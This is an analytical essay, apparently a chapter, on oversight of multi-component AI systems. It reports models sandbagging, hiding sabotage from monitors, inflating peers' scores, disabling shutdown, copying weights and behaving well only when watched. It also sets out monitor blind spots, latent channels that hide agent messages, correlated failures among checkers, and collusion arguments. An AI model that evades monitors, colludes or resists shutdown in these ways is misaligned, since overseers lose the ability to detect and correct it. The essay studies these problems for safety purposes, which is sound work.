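*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many AI companies and institutes, argues for reading models' reasoning and gives two reasons to expect a chain of thought to be informative. First, a standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if a task takes many steps in sequence, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Second, models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks even though they don't need to.

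The paper called this opportunity "fragile". Training that rewards only correct answers may let the text drift away from readable language. Penalising a model for writing about suspicious actions may teach it to stop mentioning them but still take them. Models with new designs might reason internally, without text. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. Several OpenAI researchers, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper, Gizmodo reported.

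The argument from necessity gives less support to modular systems than to single agents. Modular systems are designed to divide a hard task into easy ones, and each component may then be able to do its part without writing down any reasoning. But the components also have to send each other more messages, so some of the evidence will probably move from the chains of thought to the messages.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

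OpenAI followed the recommendation to publish when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the results were mostly bad. OpenAI compared monitors that could read only the chain of thought, only the actions, or everything. In each test, a monitor had to answer a question about the model's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer or whether the model was cheating on a programming task. On average, both the chain-of-thought monitor and the monitor that could read everything did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

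OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at greater length. It remained in two of the tests, where Astra sometimes gave a seemingly independent reason for its answer even though a planted influence had shifted it.

Astra can also complete longer tasks without a chain of thought, and the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that their length may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, because the model now needs to think in text for fewer tasks.

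Astra is also better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models a question with an instruction about their chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words or to think about something else. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI doesn't know why, but it is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the chains of thought to any significant degree.

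When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. But it did not seem able to use unrelated text to hide the reasoning that a task required. OpenAI concludes that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring for a single agent on a long task, but less so for a system that deliberately gives each component a short task.

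Most of these results come from tests that told the model to hide, so they show what Astra could do rather than what it tends to do. Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, though partly because Astra was worse at concealing confidential figures it had been told to smuggle out. Astra's chains of thought can still be very informative. In difficult simulated hacking challenges, the AI Security Institute examined a set of runs likely to tempt the model beyond its task. Astra discussed the task's limits in all of them and often went on to exceed them.

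Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design, which can pass internal results through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word, so more reasoning can happen out of sight. OpenAI is quite confident that changes to the architecture did not cause the increase in control over the chain of thought. Some safety experts were more worried that the design would set a precedent and that other companies would take it further, until nobody could read any of the reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

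### Agents that exchange internal states

Messages between components could become unreadable too. When one model writes a message for another, it turns its internal state into words, which the other model turns back into an internal state. This is slow and loses information, so researchers have tried passing internal states directly between models, which they call latent communication.

LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, is a good example. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a problem in turn:

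1. The planner reads the problem. Instead of choosing a word, it takes the vector of numbers that its last layer produces, adjusts it with a fixed matrix and feeds it back in as the next input. It repeats this for up to 80 steps.
2. The program copies the planner's key-value cache, a store of the vectors that the model computed for everything it has read and thought so far.
3. The critic receives this cache as if it were its own memory. It then thinks in the same way and passes its cache to the refiner, which passes its own to the solver.
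4. The solver writes the answer in words.

A log of this system would contain the question, the answer and, if anyone saved them, some very large arrays of numbers. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) explains that a latent step corresponds to no token, so an overseer can't look up a word for it.

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. They report up to 14.6% higher accuracy than the alternatives they tested, 71–84% fewer output tokens and about four times the speed. The gains in efficiency look more dependable than the gains in accuracy. On one set of easy science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model used 76.5% fewer tokens with LatentMAS than with text, but scored 98.8% rather than 99.1%.

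In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of 18 such methods, Liu (2026) roughly estimates that choosing one token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a single internal vector sent through these channels has room for more than 40,000. Much of that room may hold nothing useful to the receiver, but a monitor would have to consider all of it.

At first, the agents had to be copies of one model, or close relatives, because different models represent things differently. That restriction is weakening. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trained a translator between the caches of different models. When the receiving model had not seen the sender's material, this method outperformed communicating in text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and Qwen3 model pair. It also worked when a Mistral model was the sender and a Qwen model the receiver.

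Better performance doesn't prove that the agents are exchanging information. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran LatentMAS on a set of mathematics problems, where the latent messages raised a small model's score by 15 percentage points. They then replaced each message with one the sender had produced for a different problem, and 8.33 points of the gain remained. Only the other 6.67 points came from what the message contained about the current problem. With a larger model, even more of the gain remained after the replacement.

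Swapping messages shows an overseer whether their content affects the receiver, even if nobody can read them, but not what that content is. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) proposes to record each internal state that one agent sends together with the receiver's next action, learn what normal exchanges look like, and flag exchanges that are unusual and push the receiver towards harm. This could replace some of the information operators lose when agents don't communicate in text, but a person investigating an alert would still have no message to read.

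Latent communication is still mostly confined to research on small open models. It requires access to the internals of both models, so a company that rents them can't use it unless the provider offers it. But Liu expects it to do best when agents are tightly coupled, speed matters and users don't need to see the intermediate messages. All three conditions hold for the office assistant's planner and reader. Liu recommends text where people need to oversee the exchange, and an operator can still choose it, but the system will be slower and perhaps less accurate. The Singapore Consensus relied on modules having to pass information where a monitor could read it. That now seems to depend on designers continuing to choose readable messages, which their competitors might not do.

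### Who reads the records

Records can be readable but too numerous for people to read. If the office assistant handles 10,000 requests a day and each trace contains 30 entries, it produces 300,000 entries daily. Someone reading three a minute for seven hours would get through 1,260, so the company would need nearly 240 people to read them all. In practice, other models do most of the reading, as they did when METR investigated the July attack.

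Models used as monitors can read everything, but they raise false alarms. Suppose one request in 100,000 involves misconduct, and a monitor flags 95% of those cases and 1% of the innocent ones. The office assistant handles about 100,000 requests in ten days, so in that time there will be about one real case and about 1,000 alerts. Staff who investigate 1,000 alerts to find one problem may well stop looking carefully before they reach it. The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but then the monitor would miss more misconduct.

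In tests, OpenAI asked Astra to carry out sabotage in a copy of the company's own systems while doing ordinary programming work. A monitor that could read everything caught nearly all of it, but OpenAI had built that monitor with little concern for false alarms. The system OpenAI uses in practice ranks alerts and contacts the security team immediately only about the most urgent. Astra had some success in keeping its sabotage out of that top category, so a monitor may detect misconduct that no person looks at in time.

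Models used as monitors also make mistakes that better records might prevent. In two cases, a long chain of thought confused OpenAI's monitor about whether the model had received approval before or after it ran some code. A system that recorded the order of events using Lamport's method could settle this, so the monitor wouldn't have to infer it.

A monitor that checks one message at a time would also miss two kinds of attack that Kasneci and Kasneci describe. Someone can spread a harmful goal over many harmless-looking turns, or plant a false statement in an agent's memory for it to use weeks later. They recommend assessing whole interactions and recording with each action the evidence the agent used, its uncertainty and the rule that allowed the action. These details would make the records more useful but also longer.

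OpenAI says that monitoring all tool use by Astra comes at a "significant compute cost". Developers can save money by reading the records later, when computing power is cheaper or an alert gives them a reason to look. Watts and Sokol note that developers often do this with chains of thought. The delay makes little difference to an investigation after the fact, but if an agent can send a file in a second, the monitor can only report the leak.

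## Whether components that check each other fail independently

A reviewer can block a bad draft only if it notices the problem. The fourth premise, that what one part gets wrong another catches, can fail even when every component is doing its best, because a reviewer may make the same mistakes as the components it reviews. (Components that cover for one another on purpose are a different problem.)

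Designers hope that components that check each other will make unrelated mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 1% of faults would then both miss the same fault only 0.01% of the time. This redundancy works well for physical parts, which tend to wear out at unrelated times. But components that read and reason may find the same things difficult. When several fail on the same input for the same reason, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

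Suppose the orders file lists amounts in thousands of euros, with the unit given only in a footnote. The coder overlooks the footnote and reports a total that is a thousand times too small. The reviewer checks the total against the same file and overlooks the footnote too. A second reviewer would help only if it were more likely to notice the footnote.

### How uneven difficulty defeats redundancy

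*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyzes how redundancy is affected when developers build each version of a program separately but all find the same inputs harder to handle.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a separately built checker fails on input x. Its average over all the inputs the system receives, μ = E[θ(X)], is the miss rate of a single checker. On any one input, two such checkers fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over the inputs gives

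P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = μ² + Var(θ(X))

The last step rearranges the definition of variance. The term μ² is how often both checkers would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Since a variance can't be negative, two checkers fail together at least as often as independent ones would, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard.

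Checkers that tend to fail on the same inputs can miss far more together than independent checkers would. Suppose 1% of inputs defeat each checker 90% of the time, and the rest defeat it 0.1% of the time. Each checker then misses about 1% of inputs overall. Two checkers both miss 0.81%, about 81 times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently, so the second catches only about a fifth of what the first misses. An operator would need 44 of these checkers to get down to 0.01%.

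Voting doesn't help much either. If three of these checkers vote, the majority is wrong on 97% of the hard inputs, compared with 90% for a single checker.

An operator that tested each checker separately would measure a 1% miss rate for each and would not see that they tend to fail together. To detect this, it has to run the checkers on the same inputs and count how often they miss the same ones.

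### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers began arguing about whether components that check each other fail independently in the late 1970s, when some of them proposed N-version programming. In this method, several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written this way fail independently.

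Researchers had nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine each write a program for an anti-missile system that decided, from simulated radar reflections, whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

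Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. Two of the inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. These tended to be errors of understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. The students' shared teaching doesn't explain the common faults, because they involved programs from both universities. Even the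 most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same errors as others.

Voting still improved reliability. An average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and an average group of three failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of roughly 40.

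Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the one small problem they studied, for which students wrote programs of no more than about 1,000 lines. They added that N-version programming might still achieve a required level of reliability with more versions, provided engineers allowed for coincident errors when predicting reliability.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a prominent advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed even this, arguing that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They criticised the programming as casual, the testing as inadequate and the problem as too small. Their own study had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults its programmers removed before the programs were accepted.

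Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their result. They argued mainly that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input due to different faults. The UCLA study had not reported how often its programs failed together. They also noted that the study's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

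The reply presents only one side of the dispute, but later evidence supports it. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran 921,000 tests on 20 programs written for a study at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the team reached the same conclusion about independence in its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

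### Deliberately different designs

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same kind of process, so that all of them find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* gives the examples of different programming languages, testing and analysis techniques. An input that is difficult for one method may then be easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of an input under methods A and B, then

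P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X) θ_B(X)] = μ_A μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods struggle with the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. A pair with negative covariance is more reliable than independent checkers would be. Bev Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* makes the same point about redundant systems in general.

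Suppose again that each checker fails 90% of the time on a hard 1% of inputs, but that the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap. About 0.002% of faults then get past both checkers, a fifth as many as if the checkers failed independently. If the checkers share just 1% of their hard inputs, this advantage disappears, and if they share half, about 0.4% of faults get past both.

Nobody knows in advance which inputs will be hard, so it is difficult to design two checkers whose weaknesses don't overlap. The components may also share something that stays the same whichever methods they use, such as the company's instructions. If those instructions define "the quarter" wrongly, every checker that follows them will approve the wrong dates.

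Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers search for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them, but sometimes miss one. Shortly before their paper, for example, an aircraft crashed because a vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

It is also hard to prove that the components are diverse enough. US aviation rules allowed critical systems on airliners to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and a test that long would take over 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. The office assistant has to meet an easier standard. To check a joint miss rate of 0.01%, the company could plant 100,000 errors in old files and see whether about ten get past both checkers. But the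 planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Cost used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply. An operator can also add a second or third model as a reviewer for a few cents. How much this helps depends on how differently the models fail.

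Comparing two models' answers can reveal an error only when the answers differ, so it misses cases where both models give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On HELM, which covers 71 models, each question has three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

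Models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after allowing for these similarities. Even two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

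The two leaderboards suggest different advice for choosing a reviewer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer and sharing an architecture were each associated with about seven points more agreement, while a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy was associated with only one or two points more. On HELM, the same rise in accuracy was associated with more than five points more agreement, and a shared developer with about two. Buying from a different company probably helps, but less so if both companies sell very capable models.

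Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. It is necessary because two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if their mistakes are unrelated. They call the measure Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products, and it then averages over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a and b, and each question has m options, then

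c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (m − 1)

A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated ones would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always certain of their answers, they would agree on about 65% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42.

The researchers used CAPA to study models as judges, a role close to the reviewer's. Nine models marked free-text answers from 39 others as right or wrong, using only their own knowledge. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better when the same questions had a fixed answer key. Kim and colleagues found a likely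 mechanism. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one itself, so it overrates models weaker than itself.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models of different abilities and found that mistakes by models from different developers became more similar as capability rose. They don't know why, but harder questions explain little of the trend. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and an unusual architecture didn't seem to make a model's mistakes much more distinctive. If the trend continues, reviewers will make mistakes more like those of the components they check, just as the components' mistakes become too subtle for people to notice.

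Some of the measured similarity may not be real, because if an answer key contains an error, capable models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong. Multiple-choice questions also test knowledge more than the ability to check work. Verifying an answer is often easier than producing one, so the office assistant's reviewer might catch an error that it would have made as the coder. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that similarity could have different effects in tasks where verifying is easier.

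*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models and found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all of them got wrong. If the models had been guessing at random among the wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On most of these questions far more did, and sometimes all 37 did.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) had 15 models vote on questions about Colombian law. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The paper concludes that improvements have to come from better models or from grounding (giving models the relevant source texts), not from consensus.

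An operator may be able to do more with several opinions than this suggests. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so in most cases where the majority was wrong, at least one model disagreed. A vote discards that disagreement, but an operator could treat it as a reason to stop and ask a person. Swedish State Railways did something similar in the 1980s, when it controlled signals with two separately written programs and turned the lights red if their outputs differed. The drawback is frequent stops, and the method doesn't help when all the models agree on a wrong answer.

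### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a mathematical method for deciding when to stop. It is meant for outputs whose dangers nobody can see. A long program can contain a security hole that no reviewer would find, and an image can carry a hidden message without looking any different. Instead of inspecting the output, the method compares how likely each of several models was to produce it. With three models, of which the operator expects at least two to be safe, it works as follows:

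1. The program picks one of the models at random and has it write a candidate answer.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the three models would have written exactly that answer.
3. It averages the two smallest probabilities, divides the result by the average of all three, and accepts the answer with that probability.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again. After R rejections, it abstains and returns nothing.

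If the three models have a 2%, 3% and 4% chance of writing an answer, the program accepts it 83% of the time. If one model has a 40% chance of writing it and the others have none, the program always rejects it.

In general there are k models, and the program averages the s smallest probabilities. Kalai and colleagues prove that

P(unsafe output) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

In any round, the chance of returning a particular answer equals the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it, which can't be more than the average across the s safest models. Adding this up over every unsafe answer and all R rounds proves the bound. The operator doesn't need to know which models are safe, or even to define "unsafe".

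The drawback is that the system sometimes gives no answer. How often this happens depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives that answer. If s of the models are safe, s is more than half of the total, and their overlap is Δ, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most (1 − Δ/s)^R. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, this is 0.9^R. The operator would need 44 rounds to guarantee an answer at least 99% of the time, and the bound on risk would then be 44 times the risk of the safe models. That bound is acceptable if their risk is one in a billion, but less so if it is one in a thousand.

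Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary runs of an image model, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would have returned a doctored picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and with four rounds it always produced an image. The researchers acknowledge that the test was easy. The two safe sources were copies of the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third was not set up to imitate them.

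Ordinary text is much harder because there are many ways to write the same thing. If the overlap between two models shrank by 1% with every word, it would be below 1% after 500 words, and the system would nearly always abstain. Kalai and colleagues expect better results for short, tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula or a yes or no. The office assistant's reviewers could therefore use the method for their verdicts, but the planner probably couldn't use it to write letters. The method also requires the exact probabilities, which a company that rents its models may not be able to get.

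The method doesn't remove common-mode failures. If all three models overlook the footnote, they will all give the wrong total a high probability, and the program will accept it. Kalai and colleagues say that the method is better suited to a fault planted in one model than to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models. The system also answers more often when the safe models are alike, but similar models are more likely to share their mistakes.

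A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), calls this control over risk partial and proposes a version that tracks rejections so that it can identify models unsafe for a particular task.

### Simple checkers with limited authority

A checker can also differ from the component it checks by being much simpler. A few lines of ordinary software could compare each total with the previous quarter's and hold any draft in which the figure has changed more than tenfold. This rule would catch the error from the footnote, which two language models missed, but it would miss nearly everything else. Still, its failures have little to do with those of a language model, and Littlewood and Miller's result suggests that this is what makes a second checker useful.

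Engineers use a similar approach, known as runtime assurance, for aircraft and other machines. A complex controller runs the machine while the machine stays within set limits. If it is about to cross one, a simple monitor, which engineers can test thoroughly or even prove correct, switches to a basic backup controller. Engineers then have to show that the monitor and the backup are safe, but not that the complex controller is.

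*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* applies this thinking to robots that run on large AI models. In its proposed design, a decision gate examines the robot's plan and can send it back for replanning. An action gate then checks each motor command against physical limits, such as the distance to the nearest person, and can override it. The action gate doesn't depend on the AI model, so the model's errors about the scene can't cause the gate to allow a collision.

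The paper also describes what each gate would miss. A filter that enforces physical limits can't recognise that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular situation, or that a soft toy doesn't belong on a hot stove. A model that understands these things may be too slow to prevent a collision, and it can hallucinate. The paper proposes using both because their weaknesses differ. It doesn't test this design, but its argument fits the theory of coincident failures well.

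Limiting a checker's authority also reduces the harm from its mistakes. If the office assistant's reviewer can only hold a draft, the worst it can do is delay the draft or miss a problem. A reviewer that can rewrite drafts can introduce a wrong figure that no other component will check. Limiting authority also makes it safer to add more checkers, because none of them can do much damage.

A checker can be a powerful model and still have limited authority. Lu and Bengio propose such a model, called the Predictor, that only estimates what an action would lead to. Before an agent installs a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the fault, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness. Fixed thresholds would then determine whether the installation goes ahead. The Predictor could judge many situations that a simple rule can't.

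Its errors might also differ from those of ordinary language models, because its training would treat a statement such as "our product is safe" as evidence of what a company said rather than as a fact about the product. But it would learn from much of the same human writing, so it could share some misconceptions with the agents it supervises. Lu and Bengio recommend adding other controls that they describe as only "partially independent".

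### False alarms

Checkers also make the opposite mistake of flagging harmless actions, which is how a fairly accurate monitor could raise about 1,000 alerts for one real case of misconduct. In general, if a fraction π of actions are harmful, and a checker flags a fraction d of those and a fraction f of the harmless ones, then

share of flags that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If a checker has the same detection and false-alarm rates as that monitor (95% and 1%), but one action in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million actions it will flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about 0.9% of its flags are correct. If it blocked every action it flagged, it would hold up more than 100 legitimate actions for every harmful one it stopped, and the company would soon be tempted to switch it off.

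A second checker would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. If the operator acted only when both flagged an action, they would jointly flag about 90 of the harmful actions and 100 of the harmless ones. Nearly half of the alerts would then be real, though the operator would miss five more harmful actions. The extra checking would also be manageable, because the second checker would examine only what the first one flags.

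But false alarms can be correlated for the same reason as misses. Some harmless actions look suspicious to everyone, such as a message that sends a client the company's own bank details for payment. Suppose each checker flags 90% of the most suspicious-looking 1% of harmless actions and 0.1% of the rest. Each still has a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but both flag the same 8,100 or so harmless actions in a million, and only 1.1% of their joint alerts are real, which is hardly better than with one checker. A second model that reads the same message would add little, but a program that looks up whether the account number belongs to the company could dismiss most of these alerts.

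## Whether components cooperate to hide misconduct

The fifth premise is that components do not cooperate to conceal misconduct. It fails when components notice a problem and let it pass, or make it harder for others to notice. Two reviewers who both approve a wrong total because they share a blind spot are a different case, since neither intends any harm.

The office assistant's reviewer might collude with the reader component by approving a message in which it knows the reader has hidden a salary. Reviewers can also conform without sharing an aim, and one might stop checking bank details only because it can see that others have stopped. A component can even weaken a monitor as a side effect of its task. For example, it might delete a slow logging step when an employee asks it to speed up the system.

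These cases may look the same in the log, but they need different remedies. Rewarding the reviewer for exposing the reader could deter collusion, but it wouldn't help with a coder that treats the logging step as clutter.

### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints an adapted version of the chapter on collusion from Drexler's 2019 report. Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a superintelligent system that cares only about itself. He thinks collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, observe one another's choices over many rounds, and can succeed even if some refuse.

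An operator can make collusion less likely by using many components with different histories and opposed objectives, and by connecting them through few channels. It can also have each component make a single decision, with no memory of earlier ones and little information about the wider situation. Critics whose objective is to find faults are particularly useful, because any one of them might expose the rest.

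Adding components makes misconduct harder to hide only if they decide independently. Suppose a leak goes unreported only if all ten reviewers keep quiet, and each does so with probability 0.8. If their decisions are independent, all ten keep quiet about 11% of the time. If they are copies of one model reading the same draft, they will probably all decide the same way, and the figure stays close to 80%.

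Elementary game theory shows why memory matters. Suppose a reviewer gains g each time it covers for the reader, while exposing the reader earns a single reward r and ends the arrangement. After each draft, there is a probability δ that the two will deal with each other again and remember what happened. Covering pays if

g / (1 − δ) > r

If the reward for exposure is five times g, the gain from covering once, a component does better by covering only when δ is above 0.8. A reviewer that starts afresh after each draft has a δ of 0, so a reward slightly larger than g is enough to make exposure the better choice.

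Drexler argues that most of these conditions take little extra effort to meet, because designers want them anyway. Several competing proposals tend to produce a better plan, varied critics catch more errors, and a fixed model gives more consistent results than one that changes with experience. He concludes that people could safely use untrusted superintelligent systems, even for research on AI safety. He claims only that designers can prevent collusion, so it could still be common in systems that nobody designed to prevent it.

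### Yudkowsky's counterargument

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they are capable enough. In his example, one system designs tiny machines and has a hidden goal of filling the universe with staples, while another checks the designs and has a hidden goal of filling it with paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it gains by approving the design. The two never have to negotiate, and the designer doesn't need to know the checker's goal.

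Yudkowsky also gives a version that needs no such commitments. The designer hides a new superintelligence in the design, built to divide the universe between the designer and the checker. A superhuman checker would notice this, but a human wouldn't. More generally, he expects superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, because people can't reason reliably about such systems' code and so can't take part in these agreements.

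If this is right, several of Drexler's safeguards fail together. Opposed goals don't prevent a bargain when both sides gain from it. Restricting communication doesn't help if the design contains the offer, since the checker has to read the design. Components can collude even in a single decision, because a verifiable commitment replaces the prospect of future dealings.

But a bargain to divide the universe requires both systems to care about something beyond their tasks. A reviewer that only wants to find faults in the current draft would gain nothing from it. Drexler relies on components with bounded aims of this kind, and the disagreement is largely about whether developers can reliably produce them. The bargain also requires that one system can verify what another will do. There is no public evidence that current models can do this by inspecting each other's code. Copies of the same model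 have another way to predict each other, since each can expect the other to reach the same decision from the same information. Systems built from copies might therefore coordinate long before they are superintelligent.

### Which conditions current systems meet

An office assistant that runs entirely on one general model would meet few of Drexler's conditions unless the company made some changes.

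| Condition that disrupts collusion | The assistant without special precautions | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Many components have to take part | The reader and the reviewer may be enough | Require several reviewers for sensitive drafts |
| A single refusal stops the plan | The planner can reword a rejected draft and resubmit it | Send each rejection to a person |
| Components differ | All of them run on the same model | Rent the reviewer from another developer |
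| Channels are narrow | Summaries and drafts are free text | Use fixed forms where possible |
| Decisions are single and leave no memory | The reviewer remembers earlier drafts | Start the reviewer afresh for each draft |
| Components know little about their situation | The instructions describe the whole system | Give the reviewer only the draft and the rules |

The last two changes make the reviewer worse at other parts of its job. A reviewer that sees only the draft can't detect that the reader opened the payroll file, and one without memory can't detect a secret leaving the company in small pieces. An operator could assign these checks to a separate monitor that reads the full records and has no contact with the other components.

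OpenAI's agents in July 2026 met nearly every condition that Drexler says makes collusion easy, except being few in number. But similar agents don't always cooperate. *When AI Agents Clash* describes a study in which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave three Claude agents incompatible instructions in one software project, and warns that agents in shared spaces can turn to sabotage and escalation. This supports Drexler's view that opposed objectives can keep even closely related models from colluding, although the study also reports some unintended collusion.

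### Models that protect other models from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested whether eight models would carry out tasks that led to another model's shutdown. The tasks included marking the other model's answers and moving files off a server that was about to close. If a model followed its instructions, the other model would fall below a required score or lose its weights. The researchers did not ask the models to prevent this and told them only about their past dealings with the other model, for example through a company file.

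All eight models sometimes protected the other model by inflating scores, changing the settings that controlled shutdown, copying weights to another server, or behaving well only when they expected someone to be watching. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights in up to 97% of trials, and in one case changed the date on a file so that the file would qualify for transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process.

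Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that models rarely schemed to protect *themselves* unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also reproduced the weight copying with Gemini 3.1 Pro in two programs that companies use to run agents. But the researchers wrote the scenarios, and the models may have been playing a role the scenarios suggested.

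An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found the same general pattern in five of the models. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When Potter and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up, their results also differed from their original figures, possibly because Google had updated the model. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

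The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. A general reluctance to cause harm is therefore a more likely explanation than loyalty among AI systems. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its chain of thought acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification.

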